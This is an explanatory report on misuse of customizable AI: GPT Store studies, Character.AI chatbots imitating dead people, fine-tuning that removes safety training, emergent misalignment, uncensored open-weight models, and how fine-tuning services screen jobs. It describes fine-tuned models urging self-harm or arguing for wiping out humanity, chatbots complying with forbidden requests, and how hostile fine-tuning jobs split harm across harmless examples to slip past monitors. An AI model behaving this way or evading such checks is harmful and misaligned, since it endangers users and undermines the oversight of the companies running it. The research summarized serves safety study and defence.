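Only five of the 1,634 builders were seen returning, but the researchers could recognize a returning builder only if they used the same account. Their data ended four weeks after the mass removal, so anyone who returned later is missing from the count. They would also have missed any builder who took the Vortex example further and removed every suspicious word from the listing.

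### Why 0.27% is probably an undercount

Only a chatbot's builder and OpenAI can see its system prompt, so Shen and colleagues had to judge each chatbot by how its builder advertised it. If the rose gardener's system prompt told the model to help visitors poison a neighbour's dog but her listing described a gardening assistant, the researchers would have counted her chatbot as a gardening assistant.

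They could have caught some of these by messaging every chatbot, but OpenAI allowed each account 40 messages every three hours. With four accounts, sending one message to each of the 755,297 chatbots would have taken more than a year and a half, and a single question might not have exposed a hidden purpose.

The researchers did check for one kind of concealment, malicious websites displayed on builders' profiles. They ran all 26,275 website addresses from the profiles through VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security companies. Fifty of the sites had each been flagged as malicious by at least four companies, mostly for phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money) or for spreading malware. These sites appeared on 446 chatbots.

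One builder made 21 chatbots about subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency, with arrows directing visitors to a website that VirusTotal rated harmless but that sent them on to a phishing page. Another made 80 chatbots with ordinary names, including a logo designer and a coding assistant, and their pages linked to a suspected malware site. If none of the 446 were already among the 2,051, adding them would raise the share to 0.33%.

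Checks on the method also suggest that it missed some chatbots. When the researchers searched the listings that had scored below the cut-off for the word "jailbreak", they found four more misused chatbots. They also read 120 random listings from below the cut-off and found no misuse, but that sample was too small to rule out a much higher rate than their figure of 0.27%. Even if the true rate had been 2.5%, a sample of 120 would have contained no misused chatbots about one time in twenty. Su and colleagues had earlier read 1,000 listings by hand and identified eight as misused, or 0.8%. If that was a random sample and the true rate was 0.27%, a result that high would occur less than one time in a hundred, though the two teams may have applied different standards.

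The count was also low because both readers had to agree before a chatbot was included. They disagreed, for instance, about chatbots named after real murderers and those with menacing names but harmless conversation starters, so they left out all such cases.

### What Rodriguez and colleagues tested

Rodriguez and colleagues judged chatbots by their answers instead of their listings. They picked three subjects on which OpenAI had explicit rules. Builders could not make chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship, compromise other people's privacy, or help with academic dishonesty. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and were able to test 782 of the chatbots they found.

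GPT-4o then wrote five questions for each chatbot, based on its name and description. The questions were direct requests for something forbidden, without jailbreaks or invented stories. GPT-4o also judged the answers. OpenAI's rules were too vague to apply consistently, so the researchers wrote longer versions for GPT-4o to use. A chatbot failed if it gave even one forbidden answer.

By this standard, 459 of the 782 failed, or 58.7%. The rates differed enormously by subject:

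- Of the romantic chatbots, 98% failed.
- About two-thirds of the academic ones failed, many because they wrote a whole essay on request.
- Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones failed. One refused to write a monitoring tool when the request said that the target had not consented, but wrote it when the request didn't mention consent.

GPT-4o's judging seems to have been reliable for these direct questions, since its verdicts matched a human's on nearly all of 40 test answers. The researchers had also prepared questions that hid the request inside a story, but dropped them after three people who labelled a sample of the answers agreed with each other hardly more often than chance.

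### Most failures came from the underlying model

One of the academic chatbots that failed was a popular tool for searching and summarizing documents, and its builder apparently didn't intend it for cheating. When a user asked it for a university essay, it wrote one, as ChatGPT would have done.

To find out how common this was, Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, with no custom instructions. They managed this for 688 of the 782 sets of questions. The results for GPT-4 were:

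| | GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer | GPT-4 gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chatbot gave a forbidden answer | 348 | 34 |
| Custom chatbot gave none | 14 | 292 |

For 348 (91%) of the 382 custom chatbots that failed, GPT-4 also failed on the same questions. GPT-4o gave almost identical results. The builders' instructions may explain the other 34 failures, but some of these may be due to chance, since a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next.

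A builder who publishes a girlfriend chatbot still breaks the rule against chatbots dedicated to romance, even though the comparison shows that GPT-4 would play a girlfriend if asked. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't capture differences of degree. Several of the romantic chatbots took on a lover's personality throughout or advertised outside companion services, and the ordinary models did neither.

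The finding does more to excuse the builders of academic chatbots. If the underlying model writes essays for anyone who asks, the builder of a document tool can hardly be blamed when the tool does the same. Stricter review of custom chatbots would not help much, because a student whose favourite chatbot was removed could ask ChatGPT for the essay.

### How 0.27% and 58.7% can both be right

Shen and colleagues estimated how common misuse was across the store. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only a small part of it, 782 chatbots found by searching for words like "girlfriend", where rule-breaking was most likely. Even if all 459 failures had been deliberate misuse, they would have amounted to only 0.06% of the 755,297 chatbots that Shen and colleagues collected.

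The two teams also counted different things, one checking chatbots' listings and the other their responses. A homework helper with an innocent description would pass the listing check but fail the response test as soon as it wrote an essay. A chatbot advertised as a source of hate speech could fail the listing check but pass the response test if the model refused every question.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) found an even higher failure rate in an ordinary sample. The researchers took a random 5% of an older list of GPTs, found 14,904 that still worked, and tried seven attacks on each. Over 95% lacked adequate protection by their standard, and 31% were vulnerable to all seven attacks. Role-play worked on 97%, and 91% would produce material for phishing. OpenAI's ordinary models generally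 did better, though they had some of the same weaknesses.

In these tests the attacker was a visitor, and the builder may have done nothing wrong. The rose gardener's chatbot would fail if a visitor got it to write a phishing email. The 95% figure therefore measures how easily visitors could misuse custom chatbots, not how many builders or visitors tried to.

OpenAI also responded differently to the two sets of complaints. When Rodriguez and colleagues sent their evidence, the company replied after five days and directed them to a public form for reporting chatbots one at a time, which was impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots were gone. Neither team knows why OpenAI's responses differed. One possible reason is that OpenAI can easily act on a listing that advertises malware, whereas many of the chatbots Rodriguez and colleagues reported had done only what ChatGPT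 itself would do.

Cost probably didn't keep OpenAI from checking chatbots more thoroughly. Writing the questions and judging the answers cost Rodriguez and colleagues $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot. At that price, OpenAI could have put five questions to every chatbot in Shen and colleagues' collection for under $10,000, plus the cost of running the chatbots. Deciding what to do with the results would have been harder, since a test like this flags many chatbots whose builders meant no harm.

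### The GPT Store in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out GPTs in stages. A customer's post on its forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), shows that personal accounts could no longer create GPTs by 18 August 2026. Enterprise accounts lost that ability on 26 October, with some exceptions. According to OpenAI's page on appeals, existing GPTs work until they are retired in December, or until 28 February 2027 for US government workspaces and customers with an approved deferral.

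OpenAI's help pages present the retirement of custom GPTs as a move to plugins and do not mention misuse. Builders can convert a GPT into a plugin, but OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who could use a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it. If plugins reach fewer strangers, a harmful one will do less damage, but its builder can still write whatever instructions they like.

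ChatGPT also has a directory of apps from outside developers, which OpenAI reviews before listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches app submissions and rolls out store in the new year* reports that apps must suit a general audience and ask users only for essential information. Building an app takes more work than writing a paragraph of instructions for a custom GPT, which should discourage the kind of casual misuse that filled much of the GPT Store.

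### Character.AI and imitations of the dead

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. It let users create a character by supplying a name, picture, greeting and personality description, and other users could then talk to it. Most characters were fictional figures or celebrities, but the form also accepted the names of private people.

In October 2024 The Washington Post reported that Drew Crecente had found a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer Ann, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. A stranger had made it without asking the family. Crecente learned of it from a Google alert for his daughter's name. Character.AI deleted the chatbot after his brother complained on social media, and said the chatbot had broken the company's rule against impersonation.

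The same month, the Daily Telegraph found chatbots imitating the British teenagers Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing material about suicide online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered. Character.AI deleted those too. It said it was removing rule-breaking characters both on its own initiative and in response to reports, and adding to its blocklists.

A blocklist can stop imitations of celebrities, whose names a company can collect in advance, but it cannot include every private person who has died, and many living people share those names. Character.AI usually learned of an imitation when a relative or a journalist found it, after the family had already been harmed. Filtering the conversations would not have helped, because each chatbot's existence was itself offensive. The known cases do not indicate how common these imitations are, since people found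 them by looking for particular names.

Users also made characters that encouraged eating disorders, several of which the news site Futurism reported on in November 2024. As in the Crecente case, the harm came from what users had put into the characters. One spelled "ana", slang for anorexia, as "4n4", which would get past a simple blocklist.

### The lawsuits and the limits for minors

The best-known lawsuit against Character.AI was about the company's product design rather than misuse by users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, arguing that it had designed an addictive, humanlike companion and offered it to children without proper safeguards.

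A user had created the Daenerys character, but Garcia's complaint was about the product and how the company ran it. A lonely teenager could become attached to a chatbot without anyone misusing the customization tools, and the same thing could have happened with a character written by the company's own staff. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often users misuse such tools. A clearer example of misuse came in March 2025, when Garcia's lawyers found chatbots on the site that users had made to imitate her dead son. The company took them down. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

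Character.AI's main changes were meant to protect young users. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with characters by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. The ban protected minors from the kinds of conversations described in the lawsuits and from characters like the eating-disorder coaches. It did not help families like the Crecentes, because adults could still make chatbots of other people's children.

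Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but there is no evidence that the imitations of real people contributed to its collapse. In early December it announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. It says the service will keep running and the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of those under 18. The buyer will presumably also take over the characters and the job of finding those that imitate real people.

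## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

People who wrote a forbidden purpose into a GPT's instructions still had to work with a model trained to refuse. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can undo that training. In 2023, researchers spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it then complied with almost nine in ten harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the model's safety training, so customers can cause some of this damage without meaning to.

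### What happens in a fine-tuning run

For the model trained on 200 of a grandfather's letters, each training example has a system prompt ("Write as Grandfather"), a request ("Tell Anna about the garden") and a letter, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the tokens in the grandfather's letters higher probabilities.

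A number called the loss measures how far the model is from that goal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The sum runs over all 200 examples. In example i, sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ is the user's request and aᵢ is the desired answer. θ stands for the original weights, and p is the probability that the model with the changed weights gives to the answer after reading the prompt and the request. Because of the logarithm, each token in the answer adds its own loss to the total. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

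Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The program takes a batch of examples and calculates the loss.
2. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate determines how far.

Fine-tuning makes the largest corrections at tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the push is 99 times larger at 1% than at 99%. If the grandfather always began with "My little sparrow" where the model would have written "Dear Anna", the first few tokens cause the largest corrections.

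The formula has no term for safety. The program will change any weight if doing so makes the letters more likely, including weights the model needs to refuse a request for malware. The letters contain no such requests, so the loss can fall steadily while the refusals disappear.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning might weaken a model's safety training. The first is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The second is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, since a model trained only on requests followed by answers learns to answer rather than refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews later explanations. One is that safety depends on a small share of the weights. Another is that a model trained on a vast amount of general text, and then on far less safety data,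 easily reverts towards its earlier behaviour.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models in 2023. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They used three kinds of training data:

- Openly harmful data paired forbidden requests with answers that complied.
- Seemingly innocent data contained nothing harmful, but the researchers designed it to make the model more obedient.
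- Ordinary data came from public collections that developers use to make models more useful.

Each model then received 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, 30 for each of 11 kinds of forbidden use. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
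| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 seemingly innocent examples (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (ordinary questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

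The starting rates differ because each kind of data came with its own system prompt.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by members of the same team, concludes that fine-tuning mostly removed the safeguards and exposed what the model could already do. Ten examples could not have taught a model how to carry out all 330 requests on the list. The seemingly innocent examples worked almost as well on GPT-3.5 Turbo as the openly harmful ones, so screening training data for harmful text gives a company only limited protection.

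### Damage from ordinary data

Fine-tuning on ordinary data did less damage to safety training, but the customers who upload such data have done nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and assumes that the original safety training still works. The tutor may teach well but also answer questions that the original model would have refused. A student who notices the change might then use the tutor for purposes the customer never intended.

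Such a customer could easily miss the problem. The 31.8% figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca applies only to harmful requests, which most people using a tutoring chatbot or one that plays a letter-writing grandfather never make. After training on ordinary data, both models weakened most consistently on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a quick check on another subject could look reassuring.

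Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. When 500 examples of refusals were added to the dataset, the rate was 19.7%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

Given these results, a company that finds a customer's model has lost some of its refusals can't conclude that the customer wanted to remove them.

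### Why so few examples are enough

A year later, some of the same researchers offered an explanation for how ten examples could undo so much of a model's safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer.

In one study, the safety-trained version of Llama 2 began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but this rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from ordinary writing that a text that begins with an apology usually continues with a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin with a refusal, and it does much less to stop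 an answer that has already begun to comply.

The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that give the first step of a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets a score for its own answers, its answers to harmful requests soon all begin with refusals, so it rarely has a chance to learn what to do after a bad start.

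Fine-tuning on harmful examples most strongly affects the opening of a model's response. A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to a compliant opening after a harmful request, so if the training data contain such openings, those tokens have the largest losses and cause the largest changes to the weights. In one run on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

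If the first few tokens matter so much, a company could protect them. The researchers changed the loss so that fine-tuning could not shift the first five tokens far from the original model's choices. After fine-tuning on openly harmful data, Llama 2 then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the change. After fine-tuning on an ordinary collection of conversation summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarized nearly as well. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose this limit on its customers, but someone who trains a downloaded model can leave it out.

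The researchers also trained a version of Llama 2 to recover when its answers began badly. This version held up better when they fine-tuned it on ordinary data but was still vulnerable to harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports further progress from training models in stages, which made them suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

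Fine-tuning weakens some models' safety training more than others'. The same three ordinary datasets that raised Llama 2's rate from 1.5% to between 3.3% and 23.4% hardly affected Google's Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

### From insecure code to "emergent misalignment"

In all these experiments, somebody had to ask for something harmful, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also make a model give malicious answers to harmless questions. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of the results: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues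 called the effect emergent misalignment, because the bad behaviour spread far beyond the task in the training data.

Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the well-known 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the original team chose after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

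OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect extends beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

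Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it misaligned more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. When researchers did this to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. So emergent misalignment can't be just a loss of refusals. Training on bad answers seems to give the model a new tendency.

A careless customer is probably less likely to cause broad misalignment than the experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues generated their bad advice with a model they had told to be wrong. When they used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model also became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails containing some mistakes has more reason to worry about weakened refusals than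 about broad misalignment.

### Villains, overtraining and answer length

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining, its first training on a huge amount of text. Bad advice is more typical of a villain than of a helpful assistant, so training on it makes the model more inclined to imitate a villain. To test this, they separated the model's internal activity into about two million patterns and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened, one of which they called the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

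In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that the model also becomes worse at playing different characters. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 people. Before fine-tuning, it chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. After training on insecure code, it did so 73% of the time. But training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning of any kind may cause much of the change.

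Schreiber and Goldstein attribute misalignment after fine-tuning to excessive training. In their runs, models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, the researchers could have prevented the misalignment by stopping earlier and still kept at least 90% of the new skill.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the most sceptical study, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. When a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, much of the improvement depended on a difference in answer length. Wang and colleagues reported a similar cure with about 200 good examples, so their result may be worth rechecking.

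The villain explanation has the best support, because Wang and colleagues could switch the behaviour on and off, but it is less useful for predicting which models will be affected.

### Newer models

Costa and Vicente compared four models before and after training on code. They scored answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better behaviour:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
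|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 89 | 84 | 54 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 did worse than the older models from the same companies. Both Qwen models also got somewhat worse after training on secure code.

All four models are large, and size may affect whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of two runs.

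Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, none larger than 70 billion weights, on 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and scored each change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the model has gone half of the way to the worst possible result, and Δ is 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size.

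The two studies used different data, which may explain why they seem to disagree about model size. In Domingues and colleagues' study, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across eight models on the original eight questions. That fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code has a consistent effect only on very large models. Other kinds of bad data affected smaller models too.

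The two newest models in the study, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. This is encouraging but weak evidence of progress. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have missed many of its important parts. Gemma 4 scored only 0.079 on average but 0.425 on deception. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different results.

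Developers are looking for ways to make models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that choosing pretraining text that shows better behaviour did not help, as all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had trained a model on realistic situations that called for beneficial behaviour. In a post collected by PulseAugur, the company said it saw "preliminary evidence of greater resistance to harmful fine-tuning".

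Outsiders can't check how the strongest closed models would respond to fine-tuning. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest frontier model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune was the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Even a model that resisted emergent misalignment could still have the older problem of losing its refusals, while staying polite when asked harmless questions.

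### What a fine-tuning service adds when anyone can download a model

People don't need a fine-tuning service to get a model without safety training. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone can alter these and share the result. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged these models into 8,164 compressed copies, which remain when the original is deleted. Many of the copies can run on an ordinary computer.

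*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor a reason to remove safeguards themselves, but they can now download models with the safeguards already removed.

In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning removed the safety training from both open and closed models. In that respect, Stanford HAI is right to argue in its summary that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. But a model fine-tuned through a service stays on the company's computers, so the company can filter its answers, keep records and close the account, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. A criminal who could use either would therefore usually be safer with the download.

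A fine-tuning service is more attractive to malicious users if its closed model can do something that no open model can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Fine-tuning access to an old closed model therefore adds very little to what a malicious user can already get, but access to the newest one could give that user capabilities several months before open models have them.

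Those months matter more for some crimes than for others. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, argues that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested models on requests about fraud and cybercrime and found that only 5 to 7% of the answers looked ready to use or showed specialist insight. Almost all of those answers came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Harder attacks may still require a more capable model. According to 3L3C's *Open-Weight LLM Risk*, OpenAI found that its open gpt-oss models performed below its closed model o3 in tests of severe risks, even after malicious fine-tuning.

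Students using the school's tutoring chatbot may get harmful answers whether or not criminals can find better tools among open models.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

The clearest harm so far comes from image models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that altered open-weight image models have become the most common AI tools for making child sexual abuse material.

There is less evidence for text. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, identified two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that a Russian influence network called CopyCop was probably using to write articles. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built on uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud and malware, while the other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. These findings show what the makers of the malicious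 applications intended, but not how many victims the applications had.

Reports can also overstate the evidence. In January 2026 two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, published a 293-day study of open-weight models running on publicly reachable servers. In the Reuters story *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reports that the companies found hundreds of models with their safeguards removed, and describes what criminals *could* do with such servers. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, restates this as a claim that hackers *are* exploiting thousands of models.

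Many criminals apparently don't use fine-tuning. Rapid7, another security company, found that most AI services sold to criminals rely on jailbreaks, commercial models behind a new interface, or altered open-weight models. According to Transmit Security, Google's analysts found in February 2026 that some supposedly custom-built criminal models were commercial services in disguise, and that criminals often struggle to develop capable models themselves.

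Nobody seems to have published a case in which a criminal removed a model's safety training through a company's paid fine-tuning service and then used the model to cause harm. Such cases may be rare, since free alternatives exist. They would also be hard for outsiders to find, because the company keeps the training data, the altered model and the records of its use.

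## Screening fine-tuning jobs, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the service

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can check each job at four points: when the customer signs up, when the training data arrive, when the model is finished and when people use it. Most of the documented checks judge one item at a time, and a determined customer can get around them. In a 2025 study, an AI that investigated the data and the model together caught 56% of hostile jobs and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. OpenAI is now closing its service. It cited better models and cheaper alternatives when it told customers why, and did not mention misuse.

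### Checking the customer and the training data

Fine-tuning services have asked little of new customers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced the service for developers on every paid tier. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a tutorial, tells readers to sign in with a personal account and turn on billing. Payment details give the company an account to ban, but they don't reveal what the customer wants the model for. By contrast, OpenAI requires life scientists who want less restricted versions of its models to qualify for a special access program. A fine-tuning service could require something similar for its most capable models.

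The training data are easier to check. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a program first searches the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails. The customer isn't charged and gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the severity limits.

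This check can block people who are trying to stop abuse. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft for help after the check rejected her organization's training data for violent content. The organization was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and she wrote that it needed the flagged examples. Microsoft had already allowed the organization to change the filters on finished models, but that permission did not cover training data.

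Such classifiers can be valuable. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* reports that fine-tuning the company's small model Haiku to moderate forum comments, including insults and threats, raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. A model usually needs examples of threats to learn to recognize them this well.

OpenAI screens training data too, and some customers have complained about the results. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer whose file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe said it contained nothing forbidden and asked what had triggered the block. Explaining each rejection in detail would help honest customers fix their data but also help hostile ones get past the check.

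### Testing the finished model and monitoring its use

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which OpenAI tests a model after training, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the block.

Microsoft also tests the finished model by simulating a conversation with it, but checks for the same four kinds of content as in the training data. None of the four covers malware or fraud, two of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals most consistently. A fine-tuned model that writes phishing emails but still refuses to write hate speech might therefore pass.

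Google and Anthropic describe less demanding arrangements for this stage. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists an automatic evaluation after training as optional, so it can't stop a customer who leaves it off. Anthropic offers fine-tuning of Haiku through Amazon Web Services' Bedrock and says its training technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful output. A company would still need to test each finished model to know whether that held for the customer's data.

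OpenAI said in 2024 that once a fine-tuned model was in use, it monitored people's requests and the model's answers and kept running automated safety tests on the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a stricter procedure for GPT-5 and later models. A program rates the risk of each request. A customer that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. If the customer labels each of its users' requests with a code, OpenAI can block a single user instead of the whole customer. But the models that the public could fine-tune were older than GPT-5, so this procedure would not have covered them.

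AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes programs that look for harmful content in requests and answers, possibly including those of models fine-tuned on Bedrock. Amazon employees don't read the requests or answers, which protects customers' privacy but prevents them from checking whether the program was right about a suspicious conversation. Google Cloud also uses automated checks, but it may record a customer's prompts for up to 30 days if they look suspicious enough to investigate.

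### Misuse spread over harmless items

Many of these checks examine one training example, request or answer at a time. OpenAI's data check, for instance, rejects a file if too many of its examples break the rules. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue that such checks can never be enough.

A filter that checks training examples one at a time has to accept any example that is harmless by itself and looks like the model's normal output, because honest customers submit such examples all the time. If a customer builds a whole job from examples like these, and the harm lies only in how they relate to each other, the filter has nothing to reject. Making it more accurate doesn't help, because it already judges each example correctly. A bank that checks only single deposits would similarly miss someone who splits a large sum into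 many small ones.

The researchers, most of them from UK AISI, tested the idea on OpenAI's service. Their fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's checks did not stop them. Neither did a stricter monitor the researchers had built, although it caught earlier attacks. A model that picks the right answer from a list helps a criminal much less than one that writes full instructions. The test therefore shows that some forbidden information can get past the filters, but not that a customer could get as much help this way as from a model without safety training.

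One of the argument's two assumptions is that the company allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate a threat or decide whether a comment is abusive. Companies do allow such requests, and services that moderate comments depend on them. A company could ban harmful text from training data, but Davies and colleagues report that their approach can be adapted to training data with no harmful text. The company would then have to reject harmful text when people use the finished model. It could probably do that for a narrow subject such as explosives and lose few customers, but doing it for insults or fraud would shut out most moderation services.

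The other assumption, that a model can answer the same kind of question in several equally ordinary ways, is true of almost any language model. A company could reduce this variation by limiting the fine-tuned model to a short list of answers, much as Burger King limited its Subservient Chicken website to 400 prerecorded clips. That might be acceptable to a customer who uses the model to sort comments, but it would be useless to someone who wants letters in their grandfather's style.

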